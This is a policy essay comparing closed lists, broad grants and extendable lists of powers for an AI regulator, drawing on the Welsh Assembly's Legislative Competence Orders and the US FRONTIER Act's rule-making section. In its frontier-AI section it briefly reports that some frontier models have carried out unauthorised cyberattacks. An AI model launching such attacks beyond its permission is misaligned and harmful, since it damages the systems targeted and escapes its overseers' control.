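# Listed Powers or Open-Ended Authority for an AI Regulator: The Welsh Example

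## Ways to grant rule-making power, and how each can fail

Delegated legislation is law that someone other than the legislature makes, under a power the legislature has handed over. The legislature usually settles the main policy in a statute, such as an Act of Parliament or an Act of Congress, and names a minister, department or regulator who may fill in the rest. The resulting rules, regulations or orders bind people just as the statute does. Anyone who sets up a regulator therefore has to decide how much power to hand over, and in what words. For a regulator of advanced artificial intelligence, the options range from a short list of named subjects to open-ended authority to do whatever safety requires.

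### Why legislatures delegate, and what holds the delegate back

Legislatures delegate mainly because they lack the time and capacity to write all the law they need. *Delegated Legislation*, a guide from the Hansard Society, a British body that studies Parliament, explains that much of this law is technical and must be updated quickly. Most of the general public law of the United Kingdom is delegated legislation. It ranges from trivial changes, such as adjusting a figure for inflation (an example from UK Parliament's *Secondary legislation*), to the creation of crimes. American agencies do similar work through "notice-and-comment" rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version.

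Once Parliament has delegated a power, it has fairly little control over how that power is used. Under the most common British procedure, a rule becomes law when the minister signs it and stands unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. More important rules need a vote in favour. Under either procedure, Parliament can almost never amend the text, and it nearly always accepts the rule. The Hansard Society counted 16 rejections between 1950 and June 2022, none of them by the House of Commons after 1979. That count probably understates Parliament's influence, since a minister who expects to lose can quietly drop a rule. Still, a legislature that wants to limit a power it delegates does best to write the limit into the original statute (the "parent Act"), because courts will enforce it there.

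Britain's Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 lists certain legal services that the state pays for. The Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the scheme, had power to change the list by order, and tried to use it to introduce a residence test that would have denied some people legal aid. In July 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the minister, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016) reports. The power did not allow an order that excluded a group of people because of their personal circumstances, according to the Law Gazette's *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor*, so the order was *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". Administrative Law Matters' *The Basics of Judicial Review of Secondary Legislation* (2016) found nothing especially new in the ruling, which makes it a fair example of how courts decide such cases.

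The judges considered only how far the power extended and did not have to decide whether the residence test was discriminatory, as the challengers had also argued. The legal aid dispute was about a list and still reached the Supreme Court, although a list seems like the natural way to make the extent of a power easy to decide.

### Four ways to word the grant

Suppose a town council wants a park warden to make the park's rules. The council stands for the legislature and the warden for the regulator. The council can word this power in four main ways.

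| Form of grant | Definition | What the council writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list | Power over named subjects only; adding a subject takes new legislation | "The warden may make rules about dogs, bicycles and barbecues." |
| Broad grant | Power to make whatever rules serve a stated general aim, with no list of subjects | "The warden may make any rule that keeps visitors safe." |
| Extendable list | A list of subjects, with a procedure short of a new statute for adding to it | "The warden may make rules about dogs, bicycles, barbecues and any subject that the parks committee adds by a vote." |
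| Reserved powers | Power over everything except the subjects that the legislature holds back | "The warden may make any rule for the park, except on entry fees and opening hours." |

One summer, people start riding rented electric scooters through the park, which nobody on the council had foreseen. Under the closed list, the warden can do nothing until the full council passes a new bylaw, unless a scooter counts as a bicycle, which the first rider fined would probably dispute. With an extendable list, the warden asks the parks committee to extend it and waits for its next meeting. A warden with a broad grant can ban the scooters the same afternoon, provided the ban relates to safety. A warden under reserved powers can ban them without giving safety as the reason.

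The last two forms both let the warden act at once on something new, but they allow different rules. Loud music annoys people without endangering them, so a warden with a power to keep visitors safe cannot regulate it, while a warden under reserved powers can do so freely. If people keep falling into the pond after dark, the warden with the safety power can close the gates at dusk, but the warden under reserved powers cannot, because the council kept control of opening hours.

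Lawyers use the term "conferred powers" for a system in which a body may act only on subjects the legislature has given it. Both kinds of list work that way.

Extendable lists are common in statutes. British governments ban new drugs by adding them to a list under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 as information about their dangers comes in, an example that UK Parliament's *What is Secondary Legislation?* uses to explain secondary legislation. An order that needs Parliament's approval in advance normally spends four to six weeks there, according to the Hansard Society, not counting the time officials need to prepare it. Where the list is inside an Act, a minister who adds to it changes the Act without Parliament passing another one. In Britain, the power to do this is called a "Henry VIII power". The term sounds alarming, and such powers sometimes warrant concern, but ministers need them even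 to update a name or a piece of terminology in an Act. The Hansard Society believes the level of concern should depend on what a minister may do with the power, whatever it is called.

The form of a grant does not determine how much power it gives. A council that grants power over a closed list of "animals, vehicles and fire" gives away much more than one that lists "dogs, bicycles and barbecues". An open-ended grant with a modest aim, such as keeping the paths clear, might be narrower than both. Comparisons between lists and open-ended grants go wrong when one side is thinking of a list of narrow entries and the other is thinking of a list of broad ones.

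### What "safer" means

Whether a list or a broad grant is safer depends on what can go wrong, and four things can.

A *gap* is a real danger that the regulator has no power to deal with, like the scooters under the closed list. *Overreach* is the use of a power beyond its purpose, as when a warden with a duty to keep visitors safe bans a protest outside the park café, arguing that crowds are dangerous. *Inaction* is the failure to use a power, as when dogs bite people and the warden, who may make rules about dogs, makes none. *Delay* is the granting of a power too late, as when the committee adds scooters to the list in October, after a summer in which people broke their wrists.

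Overreach belongs among these even when it injures nobody, as with a ban on a protest. Misusing a power harms the people it is used against, and a council that sees its warden abuse a power may withdraw all of it, including the part that was preventing accidents.

Fixing one failure tends to make another more likely. The council can shrink the gap by widening the grant, but a wider grant gives the warden more room to overreach. It can add a procedure for new subjects, which turns some gaps into delays but leaves the gap in place whenever the committee votes no. If the council then worries that the committee approves things too readily, it can require a second vote or a public consultation. Those checks guard against overreach, but scooters keep hitting people in the meantime. Even a broad grant can end in a gap. A warden who stretches "safety" to cover something doubtful may lose in court,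 after the town has spent a year arguing over a rule that never had any force.

The choice of form affects inaction least, because permission to make rules does not oblige anyone to make them. It could still make inaction more or less likely. If the grant names three subjects, the town can see when the warden has neglected one, whereas under a broad grant nobody can point to a particular rule the warden should have written. But a closed list also gives a warden who would rather not take on the scooter company an excuse, because scooters are not on it. To be sure of getting a rule, the council has to impose a duty to make one, preferably with a deadline, which it can do under any of the four forms.

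The council has to decide how much each failure matters before it can pick the safest wording. If a new hazard turns up once in ten years and sprains somebody's ankle, the closed list is a good choice, and the warden will leave protesters alone. If a new hazard could kill a hundred people in its first week, even a month's wait for the parks committee is too long, and the town might reasonably put up with some officious bans. It also matters which mistakes the town can undo. The council can repeal a bad rule, but a business that the rule has already closed may not reopen, and nobody can reverse a death. People who disagree about lists and broad grants often disagree about how common, serious and reversible each failure would be.

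### Frontier AI and the Welsh comparison

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Laws and bills define the category differently, often by the amount of computing used to train the model. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would give an appointed official "narrow" authority to make rules, uses a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office. In December 2026, the Associated Press observed in Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that two years earlier the public knew AI mostly as a help with research and pictures; frontier models now solve complex problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised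 cyberattacks.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI laws and bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found no federal statute on the subject, but growing agreement among American states and foreign governments that developers should assess the dangers of their models, reduce them and publish a plan for doing so. These governments disagree about which dangers count, so legislators writing a list for an AI regulator would start without a consensus on what to include. Every American state bill in the comparison covers cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI commits with minimal human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation.

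The matter became more pressing in the United States when the midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. More than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two rivals for Senate majority leader that the winner should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for enforceable limits now and, later, a regulatory framework "capable of keeping pace with tomorrow's advances" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Keeping pace by statute alone is hard. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written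 for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation, and regards this as an opening for modest rules. If Congress gave a regulator a closed list of powers, every later addition would have to get through Congress and past the president in the same way.

Wales is unusual in having used several of these forms for one institution. From 2007 to 2011 the National Assembly for Wales could make laws only on subjects listed individually in a statute. The UK Parliament could add subjects through its own Acts or through orders that both it and the Assembly had to approve. Broad subject areas replaced the list after a referendum in 2011, and since 2018 the statute has instead specified what the Welsh legislature may not do.

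The comparison has one large weakness in that the Assembly was an elected legislature and a regulator is not. Welsh voters could remove Assembly members who misused a new power. Arguments for trusting the Assembly with more power because the people of Wales had elected it therefore don't apply to an AI regulator. The Welsh record is better evidence of how a list of powers works in practice, including how drafters worded entries, how long it took to add one, and who could block an addition.

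## How the Welsh list of powers worked

The Government of Wales Act 1998 set up the National Assembly for Wales as a government and a legislature in one body. The Assembly could make secondary (delegated) legislation but could not pass its own Acts. In 2004 the Richard Commission, an inquiry set up by the Welsh government and chaired by the Labour peer Lord Richard, recommended giving it that power. In June 2005 the UK government responded with a White Paper (a statement of planned legislation) that proposed moving towards this in three stages. Ministers would first write wider secondary powers for Wales into UK Acts, a practice that needed no new statute to authorise it. The Assembly would then gain power to pass its own laws on specified subjects and, after a referendum, on everything within its areas of responsibility. The Wales Office, the UK department for Welsh affairs, gives this account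 in its *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Government of Wales Act 2006* (2012). Parliament enacted the last two stages as Parts 3 and 4 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, which also separated the Assembly from the Welsh government.

### Fields and matters

Part 3 depended on a list in Schedule 5 to the Act. The list had 20 headings, or "fields", such as housing, food and tourism, which covered the areas that Welsh ministers already ran. The Assembly could make law only on a "matter", a specific subject entered beneath a field. When the Act passed in July 2006, 19 of the 20 fields were empty. Field 13, on the Assembly itself, had six matters, on subjects such as members' pay and the register of their interests. It was as if the town council had given its park warden a sheet of paper headed "animals", "vehicles" and "fire", with blank space under each heading and instructions for getting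 the blanks filled in.

Even the empty fields helped define how far the list could grow, because every new matter had to relate to a field. Under section 96 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*, the chief legal adviser of either government could ask the Supreme Court whether a proposed matter met this requirement. The procedure for adding matters could also be used to add a field, but only in an area where Welsh ministers already had some functions.

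Within a matter, the Assembly's laws, called Assembly Measures, could do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including amend existing Acts. Some general limits applied to all Measures. For instance, a Measure could have effect only in relation to Wales, and it could not change a UK minister's functions without the consent of the Secretary of State for Wales, who represents Wales in the UK Cabinet. Parliament restricted the subjects the Assembly could legislate on much more tightly than what it could do within them.

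In the terms used for the park warden, this was an extendable list, and there were two ways to extend it.

### Adding a matter by order

The better-known way to add powers to the list was a Legislative Competence Order, or LCO. It was formally an Order in Council, which the monarch makes on the advice of ministers. The order on the red meat industry, the only one to add anything to the agriculture field, went through all the usual steps.

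An order began as a proposal from the Welsh government, an Assembly committee or an individual Assembly member. Roberts and Nicholson (2011), in *Summary of the legislative powers gained by the National Assembly since 2007*, list 13 successful orders from the government and two from individual members, one on mental health and one on fire sprinklers in new homes. No committee's proposal became an order. The Wales Office's *Proposed Order in Council on Highways and Transport* (2011) put one forward in February 2011, but the system ended three months later. The First Minister announced the Welsh government's red meat proposal in July 2008 as part of the yearly legislative programme.

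The next step was negotiation with the UK departments whose work the new power might affect. Paul Murphy, then Secretary of State for Wales, wrote in a foreword to the Wales Office's *Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of the Proposed National Assembly for Wales (Legislative Competence)* (2008) that he had consulted his Cabinet colleagues about the red meat order and had their support. The Act did not require this step. But the Secretary of State would later have to decide whether to put the order to Parliament, so a proposal that a UK department opposed was presumably unlikely to succeed.

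Three committees then examined the proposed text, one each in the Assembly, the House of Commons and the House of Lords. The Assembly's red meat committee had five members from four parties and took evidence from farming unions, meat producers and the minister. In its report that December, the committee said it was satisfied that the Assembly should have the power and that the wording was neither too broad nor too narrow (National Assembly for Wales, 2008). The matter that entered Schedule 5 in 2009 had the same wording as the one proposed in 2008, except for the lettering of two paragraphs. Scrutiny led to larger changes in an order on the environment, which the two governments simplified before asking for approval because the Westminster committees had found it too complicated.

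After the committees reported, Welsh ministers laid a final draft before the Assembly, which could approve or reject it but not amend it. If the Assembly approved, the First Minister notified the Secretary of State, who had 60 days either to lay the draft before both Houses of Parliament or to refuse in writing, with reasons. The 60 days excluded any period when Parliament was dissolved or prorogued (between sessions), or when both Houses were away for more than four days. Section 95 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006* did not limit the grounds for refusing, but the First Minister had to lay the reasons before the Assembly, which had to publish them.

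If the Secretary of State laid the draft, each House voted on it but again could not amend it. If both approved it, the draft went to the Privy Council, where the monarch made the order. The red meat order was made on 8 July 2009 and took effect the next day.

Only then could the Assembly pass a law on the subject. Anyone introducing a Measure had to declare that it fell within the Assembly's powers, and the Assembly's Presiding Officer, who chairs its debates, had to give a separate opinion. The Measure then went through a general debate, detailed consideration and a final vote, and needed formal approval by the monarch. The Assembly had already debated red meat to get permission to legislate, so it debated the subject twice. It passed the red meat Measure on 10 March 2010 and royal approval followed on 11 May, according to vLex's *Red Meat Industry (Wales) Measure 2010* (2010), a reprint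 of the text.

The Act fixed only the steps for getting an order that came from the Assembly's vote onwards, and its only deadline was the 60 days. The two governments could negotiate for as long as they needed, and the committees at Westminster decided for themselves how to examine orders. When critics later called the process slow and cumbersome, the Wales Office answered that much of the criticism concerned steps outside the Act, and that section 95 itself was fit for purpose. That was a fair reading of the section, but it was a weak defence of the design because a procedure with a deadline only near the end can take any amount of time to get there. Anyone drafting a similar procedure for an AI regulator would want the deadline to run from the date the regulator asks for the power.

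There was also some confusion about what Parliament was approving. The 2005 White Paper had said that each power would be "a general and continuing one". Parliament might ask what law the Assembly had in mind, but that law would only be an example of what the power could do. Once the red meat matter was on the list, a later Assembly could use it for something nobody had mentioned in 2008. Yet in January 2010 the Welsh Affairs Committee, the Commons committee that examined these orders, recommended that each order be as well defined as possible and reflect the stated policy. A drafter who followed that advice closely would produce a matter just wide enough for the first Measure, and the Assembly would have to return to Parliament for the power to pass a second.

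Orders could also "vary or remove" matters, so the list could shrink. Removing a matter would not have undone any Measure the Assembly had already passed under it. Similarly, a regulator would lose the power to make new rules on a subject, but its old rules would stay in force.

### Adding a matter through a UK Act

The second way to add powers was for the UK Parliament to put a clause in one of its own Acts. This changed Schedule 5 in the same way, but the Assembly had no formal part in requesting or examining the new power. The Planning Act 2008, for example, added three matters on land-use planning. The Marine and Coastal Access Act 2009 added two, which allowed the Assembly to legislate for a coastal path and for public access to land beside it.

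The All Wales Convention, a body that the Welsh government set up to gauge opinion on the Assembly's powers, reported in 2009 that these clauses were quicker than orders but opportunistic, because they depended on the UK government introducing a suitable bill. For example, the Assembly could gain a planning power this way only if a planning bill was going through Parliament.

Roberts and Nicholson recorded which powers had led to a Measure, passed or proposed, by February 2011. Thirteen of the 14 orders that added matters had done so, and the exception concerned local councils' work on culture, sport and historic buildings. Only two of the seven UK Acts that had added matters since the start of 2007 had led to a Measure. The numbers are small, and two of the unused Acts dated from late 2009, so the gap might have narrowed with time. Still, a gap is to be expected, because people who have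 to get an order past two governments and three committees usually have a law in mind, whereas a power is added to a UK bill because the bill is already going through Parliament.

The unused powers still had some value, because the Assembly could have legislated on coastal access at short notice. A regulator that holds a power in reserve can likewise act sooner when a danger appears, even if it seems inactive until then.

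### What the red meat matter allowed

Matter 1.1 gave the Assembly power over the red meat industry for four purposes: making it more efficient or productive, and improving its marketing, its services to the community and its contribution to sustainable development. It was the only matter ever entered under "agriculture, fisheries, forestry and rural development". Until July 2009 the Assembly could pass no Measures in that field, and afterwards it could pass them only about cattle, sheep, pigs and the products made from them.

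Welsh ministers wanted the power for an administrative reason. The Meat and Livestock Commission used to collect a levy from the meat trade across Great Britain and spend it on promotion and development. After a review in 2005, the UK's governments agreed to merge several such bodies into one, while letting Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland set up their own boards. The farming industry in Wales wanted a separate board for red meat. Welsh ministers preferred to raise the levy themselves, but their consultation finished too late to influence the bill then going through Parliament. The resulting Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 allowed them to create a board but not to do its work themselves. They created one in February 2008 as a stopgap, and it passed many of its functions to Hybu Cig Cymru (Meat Promotion Wales), a company the ministers already owned.

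Matter 1.1 allowed the Assembly to change this arrangement by passing a Measure to impose a levy on the trade, direct the money to advertising or research, and decide who would be in charge of it. According to the Welsh Government's summary, the Measure of 2010 removed the need for a separate public body and made Welsh ministers directly accountable for developing and promoting the industry. The main purpose of the order that made this possible was to remove one board, and three committees and three chambers had considered it.

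The four purposes limited the power as much as the definition of the industry did. A Measure had to concern the industry as defined and also serve at least one of the purposes. A Measure meant only to make slaughter kinder to animals, for example, would have been hard to fit under any of them.

Milk, fleece wool and hides come from the same animals as red meat, but the drafters left out all three. Milk producers already paid a levy that covered all of Great Britain, and Welsh farmers had asked to stay in it. The British Wool Marketing Board ran a separate scheme for fleece wool. Hides had never counted as part of the red meat industry. The official notes to the *Red Meat Industry (Wales) Measure 2010* (2010) place them in the knackery trade, which deals in carcasses not meant for human food and paid no levy. The drafters were trying to fit the new power to the boundaries of existing institutions.

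The Assembly's committee also asked about including goats and deer, which the industry's witnesses opposed. Welsh venison was too small a trade to justify a levy, and a producers' group warned that adding either meat would delay the order. An official suggested that ministers could use their existing economic development powers to support venison if it ever became important. Leaving venison out did almost no harm while the trade stayed small. But the official's suggestion relied on ministers having another power, and a regulator with only one list might not have one.

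Even livestock took some care to define. Existing laws gave "cattle" various meanings, so the drafters specified that it included bison and buffalo. But a reader who saw a definition of cattle and none of pigs might infer that "pigs" meant only ordinary farmyard pigs, so the drafters added a definition that included wild boar. They left sheep undefined because the minister knew of no other animal that might count as one.

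They also copied the four purposes word for word from the 2006 Act on levy boards. A legal adviser told the committee that dropping words such as "increasing" or "improving" might have made the Assembly's power look narrower than the one in that Act. A drafter listing AI dangers would have to define terms with much less settled meanings than "pig", and would have fewer old statutes to copy from.

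### Counting the powers

Together, the two routes added 79 matters to 14 fields, according to the Wales Office. The table divides these matters by origin, using the notes to Schedule 5 of the *Government of Wales Act 2006*. It leaves out the six matters about the Assembly itself, which were in the Schedule from the start.

| Field | Matters added by LCO | Matters that came from UK Acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
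| Education and training | 5 | 17 |
| Local government | 11 | 7 |
| Social welfare | 10 | 0 |
| Housing | 8 | 0 |
| Environment | 4 | 0 |
| Sport and recreation | 2 | 2 |
| Town and country planning | 0 | 3 |
| Health and health services | 1 | 1 |
| Highways and transport | 1 | 1 |
| Welsh language | 2 | 0 |
| Agriculture, fisheries, forestry and rural development | 1 | 0 |
| Ancient monuments and historic buildings | 1 | 0 |
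| Culture | 1 | 0 |
| Public administration | 0 | 1 |
| Economic development; fire and rescue; food; tourism; water and flood defence | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **47** | **32** |

The right-hand column includes 11 matters that began as powers to make regulations. Two other Acts of 2006, passed before the list came into use, had given the old Assembly broad powers of this kind over schools and compensation for NHS patients. A special order in March 2007 converted these powers into matters, so education already had ten entries and health had one when the new Welsh government took office that May. The Wales Office does not count this conversion among the 15 LCOs. One of those 15 added no matters and only rearranged the exceptions, the topics kept back from the Assembly.

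Published totals differ. Roberts and Nicholson counted 84 matters in February 2011, because they included the six about the Assembly itself. They were also writing before the last matter, on the appointment and duties of the Auditor General for Wales, took effect on 22 May 2011. The Assembly could never use that matter because Part 3 had ceased to have effect on 5 May.

The Assembly passed 22 Measures under Part 3. Four received royal approval only after Part 3 had ended, under arrangements made to allow this.

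The number of matters is a poor guide to how much power the Assembly had. Matter 11.8 is the single word "Homelessness". Matter 20.1, on promoting the Welsh language, runs to more than a page and lists who the Assembly could require to use Welsh. They include gas and water suppliers and anyone who provides services to the public and receives £400,000 or more of public money in a year. The Assembly could impose this duty on shops only for post office counters, the sale of bus and rail tickets, and the provision of timetables. Someone checking whether a list is wide enough has to read the entries, because a long list may grant little power.

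### The second stage, written in advance

Part 4 of the Act contained a second, wider grant of power, which Parliament enacted in 2006 along with the first but did not bring into force at the time. Its list, in Schedule 7, had 20 headings that largely matched the fields. This time the drafters filled in every heading in broad terms from the start. The agriculture entry in the current text of the *Government of Wales Act 2006* begins "Agriculture. Horticulture. Forestry. Fisheries and fishing. Animal health and welfare." Red meat therefore needed no separate entry, and presumably neither did milk, wool or hides. Once Part 4 was in force, the Assembly could pass Acts on any of these subjects, apart from the exceptions listed in Schedule 7, without going back to Parliament for permission.

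Schedule 7 was still a list. The Assembly could legislate only on the subjects in it, and adding a subject took an Act of Parliament or another Order in Council. Neither Part 3 nor Part 4 gave the Assembly a broad grant, such as a power to pass any law that served the welfare of people in Wales. The change from Part 3 to Part 4 therefore replaced a list of narrow entries with a list of broad ones. It is good evidence about how finely to divide a regulator's powers, but much weaker evidence about whether to list them at all.

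Part 4 could come into force only after a referendum, which the Act made hard to call. The Assembly could start the process with a resolution supported by two-thirds of its members (40 of 60). The Secretary of State then had 120 days either to lay a draft order for a referendum before Parliament or to explain in writing why not. The draft order needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament and of two-thirds of the Assembly. If a majority of those voting in Wales voted yes, Welsh ministers could set the starting date by a further order, with the Assembly's approval.

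An LCO, by comparison, needed only an ordinary majority in the Assembly and no referendum. Parliament had made it fairly easy to add one narrow power and hard to transfer all the broad ones at once. A party with a bare majority in the Assembly could request power over red meat on its own, but it needed support from other parties to put power over agriculture to a referendum.

The Act set no date for the referendum. If nobody had called one, or if voters had said no, the Assembly would have kept gaining matters under Part 3 for as long as Parliament kept that Part in place. The referendum took place in March 2011, and Part 4 replaced Part 3 that May.

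A legislature could copy this arrangement for an AI regulator by passing a narrow list and a wide one in the same Act and stating what must happen before the wide one applies. This would settle the wording in advance and avoid the need for a second Act. But a list can go out of date before anyone uses it. UK and Welsh ministers amended Schedule 7 twice before it took effect. The 2007 changes were minor, but the 2010 changes had to bring it into line with powers the Assembly had gained since 2007 through orders and UK Acts. Without that update, a yes vote might have given the Assembly a much broader list that left out some things it could already do.

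## The case for a closed list

Welsh ministers needed an order, a Measure and almost two years to take over the work of one meat board. A closed list could be even slower, because adding a subject to it takes a new statute. Its supporters accept the delay because elected members, rather than officials, choose what the regulator may make rules about, and firms know in advance which subjects new rules could cover. The list also limits the harm a regulator can do if it is mistaken, captured by industry or under political orders. Finally, a legislature that would never vote for open-ended authority over AI might vote for a short list.

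### Why the legislature should choose the subjects

Members of Parliament have little control over a power once they have delegated it, so their one real chance to decide what a regulator will do is when they write the law granting the power. With a closed list, they must approve each subject by name, whereas a broad grant only requires them to approve an aim that hardly anyone opposes, such as public safety, and lets officials choose the subjects afterwards.

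The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills delegate too much power, made the general version of this argument in *Democracy Denied?* (2021). It said that the main policy belongs in the bill and that Parliament should delegate only the detail. It objected above all to "skeleton" bills, which contain little policy and leave ministers to supply it later. The committee could rarely see a justification for one, even in an emergency, and wanted any government that introduced one to admit it and explain what limited the power. It also complained of "disguised" legislation, meaning rules that ministers issue as guidance or protocols, often without parliamentary scrutiny.

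A second Lords committee published a companion report, *Government by Diktat*, on the same day, and UK Parliament's *Lords warn* (2021) presented the two reports as a warning about power shifting to the executive. Lord Blencathra, who chaired the first committee, told the House in January 2023 that two committees had never before acted in tandem like this (Parallel Parliament, 2023). His committee exists because an inquiry in 1992 reported "considerable disquiet" about wide and ill-defined powers. Peers were still raising similar worries in June 2026, when a Lords committee warned that a new financial services bill could make regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant, according to Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026).

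*Democracy Denied?* refers only to ministers for simplicity, but its argument is stronger against a regulator. Unlike most ministers, the head of a regulator does not sit in Parliament, answer questions there or risk losing office at an election.

The committee also rejected the claim that Parliament is too slow for emergencies, citing Brexit and the pandemic as proof. The pandemic only partly supports this, because although Parliament passed an emergency Act within a week in March 2020, ministers imposed the lockdowns themselves, by regulations under powers they already had. The speed of a British government with a majority is also a poor guide to how quickly the US Congress would act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

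Another difficulty with using the committee's argument to defend lists is that a closed list can still be skeleton legislation. "The regulator may make rules about cyberattacks" is a closed list with one entry, but it contains no policy on cyberattacks. A legislature that accepts the committee's rule has to name each subject and also write down what it wants done about it.

### Warning firms and confining the regulator

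A company about to spend billions of dollars on training a model would like to know which rules might apply by the time it finishes. A closed list shows which subjects might bring rules, but not how strict those rules will be. A Welsh dairy farmer who read the red meat matter could see that it gave the Assembly no power over milk, while a beef farmer could see that a levy was possible, but not how high it would be. AI developers would learn how strict a rule is from its draft, whether the regulator's powers are listed or open-ended. A list is therefore most useful to the people it leaves out, who can see that the regulator has no power over them.

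One reason to confine the regulator to a closed list is that legislators cannot know who will run it in ten years or who will give that person instructions. If a regulator with power only over incident reports misjudges what firms should report, the firms waste time on paperwork but can still train and release their models. An official ordered to punish a company for its politics could do so only through powers over a listed subject.

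A list protects less well against capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Established firms might want rules that keep newcomers out, and a list prevents some of those rules. But they might instead want weak rules, and a captured regulator can be lenient on every subject on the list.

### How the FRONTIER Act got its shape

The claim that a narrow grant of power can pass where a broad one cannot is being tested in Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says it is nearly 300 pages long.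 More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the part that would have overridden state laws.

On 23 July the two members introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It kept the parts on frontier models and narrowed the limits on state law. Some critics came round, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. King reports that Bullock had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The sponsors presented it as a modest measure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road" and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, saying he wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed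 into law".

The bill has not passed. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action as of September. No news of a later step had appeared by early December. Unless Congress enacts the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's history is also weaker evidence for a closed list than it looks. Cutting the draft down won support, but most of the opposition was about state laws. King mentions nobody who objected that the regulator could make rules on too many subjects. A version with narrow limits on state law and a broad rule-making power might have done just as well, but nobody has tried one.

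### The five subjects in section 3

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives rule-making power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Section 3 lets this official make rules on five subjects and requires notice and comment for every rule.

| Subject of the rules | Must or may | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | Must | Within 180 days of enactment, then a review at least once a year |
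| Licensing and oversight of independent verifiers | Must | Within 180 days |
| Which changes to a model or framework count as significant | Must | Within 180 days |
| Report formats, redactions, and how state attorneys general sign up for reports | May | None |
| Increases in the bill's coverage thresholds | May | A review at least every two years; an increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication |

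Two clauses elsewhere let the Under Secretary require extra information in particular reports. The bill has no general clause, common in American statutes, allowing any rule needed to carry out the Act. The list is therefore closed, and the sponsors' word "narrow" fairly describes how many subjects it contains.

The entry on frameworks is wider than it looks. A framework is a company's own published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary's rules must cover, "at a minimum", everything the bill already requires of a framework, such as cybersecurity and decisions about internal use, so they can also go further. Because a large developer must comply with its framework once it has written one, a rule about what the plan must contain could become a rule about how the company trains and releases models. A court might resist a very ambitious rule of this kind, but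 the entry is still closer in breadth to the Welsh matter that read "Homelessness" than to the one on red meat.

The entry on verifiers includes a limited version of a broad grant. Verifiers are private organisations that would judge whether the very largest developers are safe enough. The bill lists what the licensing rules must cover, from conflicts of interest to the handling of trade secrets, then adds "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. Congress would set the scheme's limits and leave the details within them to the regulator, which seems a sensible use of general wording.

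The Under Secretary can raise the coverage thresholds, the numbers that decide which models and firms the bill covers, but cannot lower them. A small developer can therefore be sure that only Congress can bring it under the Act, which is the assurance that supporters of a list want firms to have. But the same rule lets a captured regulator release companies from the Act, while a diligent one has no way to bring more in. The bill offers some protection by requiring each threshold to be at the level that best covers the developers who present catastrophic risk. King, who wants the bill to pass, thinks the Under Secretary should be able to move the computing threshold either way.

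Elected members would keep less control than a list of five subjects suggests. The bill would require the very largest developers to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Verifiers would apply this standard, using methods that they propose and the Under Secretary approves. How much risk of mass death to accept for a given benefit must be one of the largest policy questions in AI regulation, and Congress would leave most of it to private organisations. King considers this the bill's great strength, because technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to delegate, but elected members would still not have settled the main policy. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the opposite view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), holding that decisions about which risks society should accept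 must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

A closed list also depends heavily on its exact wording, and the bill is still rough. According to the summary from Congresswoman Trahan's office, frameworks must meet the minimum requirements in the Under Secretary's rules. But Section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework and the fines for breaching it, does not mention those rules. A court would probably treat a "minimum requirement" as binding anyway, but a company facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would argue the point. Congressional staff could easily fix this before enactment. Afterward, an official with a closed list would have to ask Congress to fix it, while one with general power to carry out the Act might be able to do so by rule.

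### Making the regulator use its powers

Listing an AI regulator's powers does not ensure that it will use them. The regulator could have power over all five subjects in the bill for years and write no rules, just as the Welsh Assembly left several of its powers from UK Acts unused.

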